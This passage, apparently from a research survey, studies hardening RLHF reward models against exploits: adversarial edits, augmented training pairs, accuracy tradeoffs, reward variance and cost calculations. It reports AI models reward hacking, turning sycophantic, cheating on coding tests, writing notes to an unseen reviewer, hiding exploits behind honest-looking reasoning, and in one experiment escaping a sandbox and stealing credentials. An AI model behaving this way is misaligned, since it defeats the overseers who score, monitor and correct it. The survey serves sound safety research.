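*HARVE* (2026) describes a method that requires no retraining. It compares the reward model's internal states on matched good responses and exploits to find directions associated with particular kinds of exploit. It then removes those directions from the scoring layer's weights, so the features they represent no longer affect the score. On eight reward models, this improved robustness more than fine-tuning did and preserved general performance. However, a good response with the same features also loses whatever they contributed to its score, and developers must collect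 examples of an exploit before they can remove it.

### Mismatched responses as extra training data

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for robust reward model, adds training pairs without searching for exploits. It builds the new pairs using responses written for other prompts and labels them by three rules. If both responses were written for the prompt, the original label stands. If only one was, that response is labelled the winner. If neither was, the pair is labelled a tie.

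The extra pairs weaken any association between quality and features that don't depend on the prompt. In the original data, about 60% of preferred responses were longer than the rejected ones, so a reward model could do fairly well by favouring length. After augmentation, the data also includes pairs in which a long, neatly formatted response is rejected because it answers the wrong question. The method could produce 14 new pairs per original pair, but most are too easy to teach the model much. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled half of them and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

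They tested the result with policies built on Gemma-2-9b-it. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8, RRM | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64, ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64, RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
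| DPO, ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO, RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

The gains in win rate are large after correcting for length and modest otherwise, which means much of the improvement is similarly good answers in far fewer words. RRM also raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on its reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that style matters less in mathematics and coding. That would explain why removing its influence didn't help there, but not why accuracy fell. For such tasks, they suggest using a checker instead of a learned reward model.

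RRM's labels assume that an answer to a different question is worse, which is a much safer assumption than Adv-RM's. It is almost always true, with exceptions such as a request for clarification that would suit many prompts. Because it holds whether the answer's style is familiar or not, the new pairs do little to teach the reward model to penalize novelty. RRM's weakness is its narrow coverage. It can reduce a general preference for length, lists or stock phrases, but not an exploit tied to the prompt, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken claim or inventing a relevant study.

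Bukharin and colleagues found RRM a strong baseline, though policies trained with Adv-RM were more stable. In their setup, RRM added two to five times the original number of pairs. If training time grows with the amount of data, the extra pairs add about 64 to 160 GPU-hours, compared with 448 for two rounds of Adv-RM. REFORM adds less data than RRM and was more robust in Pathmanathan and Huang's tests, but its labels are less certain. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the methods can also be combined. Developers could use RRM to remove general preferences for style, then run the more compute-intensive adversarial search only if policies still find exploits, and have people check the labels before retraining on them.

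## Whether hardening lowers preference accuracy, and whether that matters

Retraining a reward model to resist exploits could make it worse at predicting preferences. One reason to expect this is that image classifiers trained to withstand small adversarial changes to an image often label ordinary images less accurately than normally trained classifiers. In reward models, the measured losses in accuracy have mostly been small, and preference accuracy has been a poor guide to the quality of policies trained with the reward model.

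### Why a loss is expected

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses an explanation from vision research by Ilyas and colleagues. A model learns some features that predict the right answer in ordinary data, but an attacker can change these features without changing the right answer. Robust training makes the model rely on them less, so it loses the information they carried.

Length can help a reward model predict which response people prefer, but a policy can exploit it by padding. Suppose, in an invented example, that a reward model combines two independent, normally distributed signals: the substance of the responses, which alone identifies the preferred one 70% of the time, and their length, which alone does so 60% of the time. The best combination of the two is right 72% of the time. If a policy then pads the worse response enough to shift the length signal by two standard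 deviations, the combination is right only 39% of the time. A model that ignores length is still right 70% of the time, so it is robust to padding but 2 points less accurate on ordinary pairs.

Hardening lowers preference accuracy only if the exploited feature helps predict preferences in ordinary data. Missing punctuation and gibberish in the middle of a text don't, because ordinary responses almost never contain them, so a reward model can learn to penalize them without losing accuracy on ordinary pairs. The chat assistant's needless lists don't help predict preferences either, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

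Attacks on image classifiers usually change the image too little to affect its correct label. The vision result therefore doesn't cover the accuracy a reward model could lose when adversarial training labels good but unfamiliar responses as rejected.

A reward model's accuracy measures how often it agrees with labellers. If labellers favour long answers for their length alone, a reward model that ignores length will agree with them less often but may still train a better policy.

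### Training against edited text

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured both robustness and accuracy in reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used four attacks:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words.
- HotFlip swaps use the reward model's gradients to choose replacement tokens that should raise the score.
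- Plausible swaps replace words with ones that a separate language model considers likely in context, so the text stays more readable.
- Sentence injection inserts an unrelated sentence into a good response.

The three editing attacks change a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one, trying 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. The researchers ran them on 100 RewardBench 2 prompts that every model had originally ranked correctly, with three rejected responses per prompt. Sentence injection succeeds if the extra sentence raises the score at all.

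To harden the reward model against simple edits, HotFlip swaps and injected sentences, the researchers made one such change to each response during training and added a penalty to the usual preference loss:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r_\theta(x,\tilde y) - r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the changed version of response $y$, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty, which applies only when the change raises the score. A fourth method, projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts each token's numerical representation slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains on the shifted version as well. A fifth trains the model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Combined training uses every method except paraphrasing.

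The table shows how often each attack succeeded at medium strength. Accuracy is the average of the scores on RewardBench 2 and PPE, a benchmark of human preferences.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Plausible swaps | Injected sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
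| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Injected sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Combined training gave the broadest protection, though plausible swaps still nearly always succeeded. It also raised the average number of simple edits in an attack from 98 to 276. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. On RewardBench 2 alone, it fell from 65.3% to 65.1%, well within the noise. That benchmark has 1,865 prompts, but its score gives six domains equal weight, and one domain has only 102 prompts. The scores of two equally good reward models would typically differ by about 0.9 points by chance if 10% of prompts were scored correctly by exactly one of them.

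Stronger training did not consistently lower accuracy further, as it should have if robustness steadily reduced accuracy. Each cell below gives the success rate of the attack the model was trained to resist, followed by the model's accuracy.

| Training | Low strength | Medium strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 87.3%, 62.7% | 67.0%, 63.0% | 29.7%, 63.6% |
| HotFlip swaps | 93.7%, 62.7% | 68.3%, 63.2% | 42.0%, 62.8% |
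| Injected sentences | 0.35%, 63.5% | 0.03%, 63.4% | 0.02%, 64.3% |

The range of strengths tested limits this result. Tamber and colleagues chose the medium strength for its low loss on held-out preference pairs, then picked low and high strengths that still had a lower loss than ordinary training. The sweep therefore leaves out settings strong enough to do obvious damage. The penalty is also unusually safe, because adding a random typo or an unrelated sentence almost never improves a response.

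Measured robustness depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches. In a similar test on a hardened search model, simple edits succeeded 9% of the time with a small attack search and 78% with the full one. RLHF gives a policy many attempts to exploit the reward model, so testing with a weak attack could make the reward model look safer than it would be in training.

A more accurate reward model isn't necessarily more robust. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on 26 million preference pairs with no known adversarial training. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 84.1 on Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 leaderboard, compared with 74.7 for the 3-billion-parameter model. Yet simple edits succeeded against 84.0% of responses for the larger model and 57.3% for the smaller one.

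### Policies trained on the hardened models

Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against 8-billion-parameter reward models that had undergone combined training at two strengths. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting policies with those from an ordinary reward model on 1,774 prompts. The last two columns show wins and losses for two KL coefficients.

| Reward model | Held-out loss | Accuracy | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
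|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.157 | 66.9% | – | – |
| Combined, medium | 0.154 | 67.8% | 46.3% to 42.6% | 46.1% to 39.9% |
| Combined, high | 0.158 | 67.1% | 46.5% to 42.5% | 45.8% to 38.9% |

The high-strength model's held-out loss was only 0.001 worse than the ordinary model's, and its accuracy was 0.2 points higher, but the judge preferred the policies it trained. Tamber and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness has benefits that static measures don't capture. The experiment shows that two reward models with almost equal accuracy can train different policies, but not how much accuracy a developer could give up before robustness stopped making up for it.

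The policies trained on hardened models had a statistically significant advantage, but the test accounts only for variation between prompts, not between training runs. These policies also stayed closer to the reference model, possibly because they exploited the reward less or because they learned more slowly.

### Adv-RM's scores by category

Bukharin and colleagues report RewardBench scores for Adv-RM, which retrains a reward model on exploits that a second policy found. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

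| Category | Ordinary reward model | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Chat-Hard | 61.2% | 64.0% |
| Safety | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Reasoning | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Overall | 83.3% | 84.0% |

Chat has 358 pairs, Chat-Hard 456 and Safety 740. The reported scores correspond to whole numbers of pairs at these sizes. The drop is therefore 4 pairs in Chat and 2 in Safety. Even if Adv-RM got 4 Chat pairs wrong that the ordinary model got right, and made no gains on other Chat pairs, a split that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight.

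The gain in Chat-Hard is 13 pairs, which is significant at the 5% level only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 44 of the 456 pairs. The models were trained separately and each is wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so they could easily disagree on more than 44, and this gain may be noise too. The scores are consistent with no change in accuracy.

The RewardBench scores may also hide a real loss in accuracy, because Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep. If adversarial training had lowered accuracy late in training, this procedure would tend to pick an earlier checkpoint. Testing the chosen checkpoints once on a separate set of preference pairs would give a fairer comparison.

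### When the preference labels are unreliable

Distributionally robust training prepares a model for wrong labels instead of adversarial text. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies it to rankings of four responses. The method trains the policy directly, as DPO does, so the scores come from the policy's own probabilities.

Their loss assumes that an adversary can replace the observed ranking with the worst possible one, with probability ρ:

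$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho\,\ell(\text{worst ranking})$$

Here $\ell$ extends the Bradley-Terry loss from pairs to longer lists. The worst ranking is always the reverse of the model's current order, so sorting the scores finds it without trying every possible ranking, of which a list of four has 24.

With two responses, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores grows. The robust loss is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is 2.9 points for ρ = 0.05 and 2.2 for ρ = 0.10, so a larger ρ makes the model less confident.

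The next table gives Kendall's τ for Qwen3-8B on clean test rankings, after training on clean or deliberately corrupted ones. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training rankings | Ordinary loss | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest two responses swapped in every list | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
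| Wrong response ranked first in 40% of lists | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong response ranked first in every list | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

On clean data, the robust loss with ρ = 0.05 did worse than the ordinary one by 0.015, equivalent to about 0.8 points of preference accuracy. When every list had the wrong response on top, it did better by about 2.2 points. Its gains under milder corruptions were smaller than its drop on clean data. At ρ = 0.10, the robust loss did worse than the ordinary one in every row, so too much robustness lowered accuracy without protecting against corruption.

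A similar pattern appeared when a reward model ranked four fresh responses at each step of training. GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers over the dataset's chosen answers 23.8% of the time with the ordinary loss, 28.9% with ρ = 0.05 and 25.8% with ρ = 0.10. The best ρ for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B was 0.02, so developers would need to tune ρ for each model.

### A correction that can cost a lot of accuracy

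*Preference Instability in Reward Models* corrects a finished reward model without retraining it. It first edits pairs of responses in ways that preserve their meaning but reverse the model's preference. Some edits are paraphrases, and others append stock phrases, such as a warning after the better response and an assurance of safety after the worse one.

The method then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the reward model's internal state as many features, few of which are active at once. Altered text activates some of these features unusually strongly. One correction, steering, reduces them by the same factor in every response. The other uses all the features to learn an adjustment to the score, with a penalty for changing the scores of ordinary responses.

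The table shows the accuracy of two reward models on a harmlessness test. Before correction, the Llama model scored 87.0% on RewardBench 2 and the Qwen model scored 83.0%.

| Model and change to the text | Correction | Ordinary pairs | Altered pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, paraphrase | Steering | 85.8% | 29.5% | 81.4% |
| Llama 8B, paraphrase | Learned | 93.8% | 20.5% | 87.1% |
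| Llama 8B, stock phrase | Steering | 83.9% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Llama 8B, stock phrase | Learned | 96.1% | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen 4B, paraphrase | Steering | 76.8% | 44.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 4B, paraphrase | Learned | 93.5% | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 4B, stock phrase | Steering | 74.8% | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 4B, stock phrase | Learned | 93.9% | 95.2% | 82.6% |

Steering lowered Qwen's RewardBench 2 score by 23 to 25 points, far more than any loss in the adversarial training experiments above. This fits the explanation from vision, since the suppressed features evidently helped the model judge ordinary text. The learned correction changed the score by less than a point. It was also much more effective than steering on stock phrases, so robustness to those phrases did not require giving up ordinary accuracy. On paraphrases there was a tradeoff, because steering recovered more of the reversed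 preferences than the learned correction did but lost more ordinary accuracy.

The figures for ordinary pairs exaggerate the loss. The test includes only pairs that the uncorrected model got right, so accuracy starts at 100% and a correction can only lower it. A correction that fixed as many ordinary errors as it introduced would still appear to reduce accuracy, so RewardBench 2 is the fairer measure.

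A developer can therefore lose a lot of accuracy by hardening carelessly. REFORM had the same problem when it fine-tuned a reward model only on exploits, and accuracy fell almost to chance. The methods that kept their accuracy all either trained on ordinary preferences at the same time or penalized changes to ordinary scores.

### An accurate reward model can be slow to learn from

Preference accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of these differences through reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across the policy's responses to the same prompt.

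A policy learns by making responses more likely when they score above its average and less likely when they score below it. If all the likely responses score almost the same, the policy has little to learn from, even if the tiny differences put them in the right order. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise true quality by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance of the starting policy}\big)^{-1/3}$$

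if everything else is equal. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one very good response a much higher score than all the rest, so the policy learns that response quickly.

To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and measured true quality with a gold reward model. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. A sixth proxy ranked every response as the gold model did but gave scores that were closer together. They put all the reward models on a common scale before measuring variance.

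| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first two passes through the prompts, training on one proxy improved true quality more than training on the gold reward. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of response. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one built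 to be accurate but to produce slow improvement, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

Accuracy mattered more later in training. With the proxies, true quality levelled off sooner than with the gold reward and could then decline. More accurate reward models also usually reached a given true quality with less KL divergence. Low variance delays the peak in true quality, while low accuracy tends to lower both the peak and the final quality.

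Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Moving the scores closer together without reordering them doesn't change which response it picks, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this method.

### Whether hardening squeezes scores together

The hardening experiments above don't report reward variance before and after, so the effect on learning speed is a matter of inference. For pessimism, the variance of the penalized reward $r - \lambda u$ is

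$$\mathrm{Var}(r) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,u)$$

The penalty reduces score variance if high-scoring responses also tend to be more uncertain. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the uncertainties have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.8. With λ = 1, the variance falls from 1 to 0.45, and the minimum training time in the bound rises by about 30%. If scores and uncertainties are uncorrelated, the variance rises to 1.25, but the increase doesn't help the policy because it reflects uncertainty rather than quality.

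Ensembles have a more mixed effect. Razin and colleagues suggest that using several reward models makes a flat objective less likely, since some of them may separate the responses well. An ensemble does protect against picking one unusually flat reward model, but its mean score typically has lower variance than a single member's score, because the variance of the mean can't exceed the average variance of the members.

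Distributionally robust training limits the gap between scores, which also compresses them. The penalty that Tamber and colleagues use could compress scores too, because a reward model that responds less to the text is less likely to raise its score after an edit. Their policies' lower KL divergence would fit this explanation. The judge still preferred those policies, so any slowdown did not cancel the benefit.

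If hardening shrinks every score by the same factor, the developer can undo the effect by rescaling the rewards or lowering the KL coefficient β. Tamber and colleagues rescaled their rewards before training. Uneven changes are more serious. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer with reward 0.6 50% of the time, an excellent one with reward 1 1% of the time, and a useless one with reward 0 otherwise. In the simplest model of policy learning, each answer has its own adjustable weight, which grows at a rate proportional to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. At the start of training, the mediocre answer's weight therefore grows 21 times as fast as the excellent one's.

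Now suppose pessimism lowers the excellent answer's reward to 0.7 because that answer is unfamiliar. The ratio rises to 37, so the policy moves even more strongly toward the mediocre answer. Preference accuracy is unchanged because the three answers are still in the right order. Reward variance falls only from 0.094 to 0.091, so a developer who checked just these two measures would miss the problem.

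Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this attraction to common, mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. Giving such an answer too low a score can therefore help. In the example, scoring the mediocre answer at 0 makes its weight shrink while the excellent answer's weight grows. Hardening that lowers the scores of stock answers might therefore speed up learning, even though a benchmark would count some of the lower scores as errors.

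They also prove that errors on very improbable responses barely affect the policy during a limited period of training. The longer the training, the rarer those responses must be for the result to hold. Fixing a bizarre exploit may therefore make no difference in a short training run but a large difference in a long one, even if benchmark accuracy stays the same. The proofs assume a simplified policy and exact gradients, so they indicate which effects to look for but not their size.

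### How well accuracy predicts policy quality

In experiments by Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-n results better than they predicted PPO results, which fits the theory above. Later studies give more reasons to doubt that small differences in accuracy show how much hardening harms the results of reinforcement learning.

*R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that judge responses in writing, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. It then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. The benchmark accuracy of the two reward models did not reflect any difference in their robustness.

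*Nemotron-Cascade* reached a similar conclusion with reward models of different sizes. RewardBench scores tracked quality overall, but a higher score did not reliably lead to a better result on Arena-Hard, and vulnerability to exploits mattered more. Policies trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their rewards by writing longer answers, while response length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. Policies trained with the larger model were also about 3% more accurate on a mathematics competition test, but coding results differed by less than 1%.

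The reward model that produces the highest true quality also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues found this by training several policies with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The least accurate model had the highest reward variance and produced the largest gains in its own score, but those gains didn't carry over to true quality. The most accurate model was not always the best either. A developer who hardens a reward model should therefore test it with the policy it will train.

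Some weak correlations in this literature provide little evidence. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks of how well reward models adapt to individual users. The rank correlation with PPO results was 0.37 for its own benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for the other two. All the rank correlations it reports are multiples of 1/35, which is consistent with a sample of only six reward models. With six, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant by the usual test, so these figures are not enough to determine whether the benchmarks predict policy quality.

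Other measures may predict policy quality better than plain accuracy does. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) freeze a reward model and train a small classifier on its internal state to recognize six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. They report that the classifier's accuracy correlates strongly with the quality of policies trained with PPO. However, the classifier tests only whether the internal state represents these qualities, not whether the reward model's score uses them well, so a reward model could pass even if its hardened scoring layer ignored correctness.

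Shang and colleagues instead adjust accuracy itself, weighting each wrongly ordered pair by how much the error is expected to harm training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, their versions usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. A one-point change in benchmark accuracy after hardening is therefore weak evidence of harm or benefit for a developer using reinforcement learning. It is stronger evidence for a developer using best-of-n, provided the change is larger than the noise and the test responses resemble those the system will choose between.

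## Deciding whether the protection is worth its price

Hardening has drawbacks in every training run, but it helps only in runs where the policy would otherwise have exploited the reward model. A team has to weigh a small, certain loss against the chance of a larger one. It also has to compare hardening with other uses of the same money and compute, such as new human labels or better monitoring.

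### The break-even calculation

Suppose a defence lowers quality by $c$ on every run. Without it, the policy exploits the reward model with probability $p$, and each exploited run causes a loss of $L$. If the defence always works, it pays when

$$c < pL$$

With $c = 1$ and $L = 8$, hardening the reward model is worthwhile when $p$ is above 12.5%. Both $c$ and $L$ can be measured in points of win rate or in dollars, as long as they use the same unit, and $c$ should include the extra compute.

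Most defences only reduce the probability of exploitation from $p$ to $p'$, so the condition becomes $c < (p - p')L$. A defence that halves the probability of exploitation is worth using only when $p$ is above 25%.

Monitoring lowers the loss. If a team catches a share $d$ of exploited runs before release, and each catch costs $r$ for rolling back and retraining, the average loss from an exploited run is

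$$dr + (1-d)L$$

The table applies these formulas to invented cases, all with $c = 1$.

| Case | Average loss per exploited run | Hardening pays if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring, defence always works | 8 | 12.5% |
| No monitoring, defence prevents half of exploited runs | 8 | 25% |
| Monitoring catches three-quarters at a cost of 1 each, defence always works | 2.75 | 36% |
| Nobody notices and two later models inherit the exploit, defence always works | 24 | 4.2% |

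Suppose monitoring takes 0.5 per run and $p$ is 20%. The expected total is then 1.6 with no protection, 1.05 with monitoring alone and 1.0 with a perfect defence alone. A defence that prevents only half of the exploited runs brings the total to 1.8, which is worse than no protection.

A defence can also make monitoring harder. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models on coding tasks with known loopholes. They found that a model trained with a KL penalty could still learn to exploit the loopholes while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Suppose a penalty halves $p$ from 20% to 10%, but monitoring then catches only a quarter of exploited runs instead of three-quarters. With the numbers above, the expected loss rises from 0.55 to about 0.63, before counting any quality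 lost to the penalty.

A clean record is weak evidence that $p$ is low. After 20 similar runs without exploitation, $p$ could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a $p$ of 12.5% at the same confidence takes 23 clean runs, and the result holds only if the team would have noticed an exploit in any of them.

An estimate of $p$ from one model may not hold for another either. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned open models on one set of coding exploits and tested them on others. Qwen models used the new exploits significantly more often only when prompted to hack, while GPT-OSS models did so with or without such a prompt.

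### What exploited rewards have cost laboratories

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It began a full rollback four days after the rollout started, so $L$ included an emergency withdrawal and a short period of harm to users.

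A milder exploit lasted much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score responses containing those words higher than other responses to the same task. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

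The habit also spread to responses generated without the personality prompt, and text containing it entered the data for fine-tuning later models. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but did not find the cause until after GPT-5.5 had started training. A more harmful habit could have spread the same way, so $L$ should include the cost of cleaning the data and correcting later models.

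Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an exploit that the company caught during training. In February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept adding caveats to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training environments (the tasks and whatever scores the responses). In the formula, $r$ stands for the lost training and the repairs.

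By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training.

Such dismissals lower $d$ even when the monitor is good. If a monitor catches 90% of exploited runs but reviewers dismiss a third of those warnings, the team catches 60%. In the invented example, this raises the average loss from 1.7 to 3.8.

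### Whether exploiting a reward spreads to other misconduct

Exploiting a reward does more harm if it also leads the policy to misbehave elsewhere. Most of the evidence that this happens comes from coding tasks, where the reward is based on tests instead of a learned reward model.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced part of a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by exiting before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers. The control was a patched version of the tasks in which neither method worked.

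They then measured misconduct in automated conversations and in two scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague. Over five runs per condition, misconduct rose as the policies learned to cheat, but it did not rise in runs where the policy never learned to cheat.

Inoculation prompting, a small change to the training prompt that describes cheating as acceptable, prevented most of the spread. The policies still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were close to those of policies that had not. The method therefore lowers $L$ without lowering $p$, and it takes almost no compute.

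Teaching the same idea in advance did not work. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke approvingly of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct, while cheating policies trained without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. A team that relied on the model's stated views would have thought the documents had worked.

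These results come from one model and one set of tasks, and because the tests were incorrect, cheating was almost the only way to earn a reward. Golechha and colleagues found severe misconduct on some evaluations but not on others. They also found no benefit from inoculation prompting, as Jose and Stastny note. Two other open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, learned to cheat on a wide range of coding tasks but showed almost no misconduct where there was no reward to gain.

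The most severe results come from a much larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments known to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, it never made unauthorized attacks. The trained model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, however, so ordinary alignment tests could easily have missed the problem. A normal run would include far fewer exploitable environments, so this experiment is better evidence of how bad the outcome can be than of how often it happens.

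Real incidents are harder to attribute. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to several cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. When it later assessed four such incidents, Anthropic focused on how one model had used biased reasoning to dismiss signs that its targets were real. It found no single root cause, and this kind of reasoning had not become more common during reinforcement learning.

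Beigi and colleagues provide evidence closer to RLHF. They trained a policy to exploit a reward model on coding tasks, and its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. When they trained a policy to exploit a reward model through sycophancy, its rate of cheating on code rose from 4.2% to 28.3%. Both baselines are the model before reinforcement learning, so some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning in general. The policies were also trained to evade a detector, which ordinary RLHF doesn't do.

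A team can allow for this uncertainty by using an average loss. If 99% of exploited runs cause a loss of 8 and 1% cause a loss of 1,000 because the misconduct spreads, the average is about 18, and the break-even probability falls from 12.5% to 5.6%. A loss of 1,000 is more plausible for an agent with access to real systems than for a model that only writes summaries.

### Fresh labels and a retrained reward model

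In iterated RLHF, people label responses from the latest policy, and the team retrains the reward model on those labels before training the policy again. Like adversarial training, this corrects the reward model's errors, but people decide whether each unusual answer is good or bad.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a gold model labelling 1,000 prompts per round. With the first round's reward model, gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive with every method tested for combining the preference data. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

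Even a reward model trained only on the newest labels avoided the collapse, although it had no more data than the first one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from labelling the current policy's responses, not just from having more labels. A team with a fixed labelling budget should save some of it for later rounds.

Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold reward was no higher than zero in rounds three and four.

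Four rounds require four policy training runs, and reward model training takes longer each round because the labels are pooled. Labellers also bring any shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, to every round, so relabelling works best against exploits that people can recognize.

### Larger reward models and checkable rewards

The same experiment compared reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters. The larger models led to higher gold reward throughout, with the greatest gains when the team used the mean or minimum score of reward models from several rounds. With the smaller models, combining scores or weights did no better than using the newest reward model alone.

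Both models are very small by current standards, but the result agrees with what Gao and colleagues found. Larger reward models can still be vulnerable, as the attacks on the Skywork models showed, so a team should test a larger model with attacks before running it on every response.

For tasks with a definite answer, a program can replace the learned reward. This removes errors from human preferences, but the program may have loopholes. EleutherAI built a testbed with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed checker, plus one secure checker. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment.

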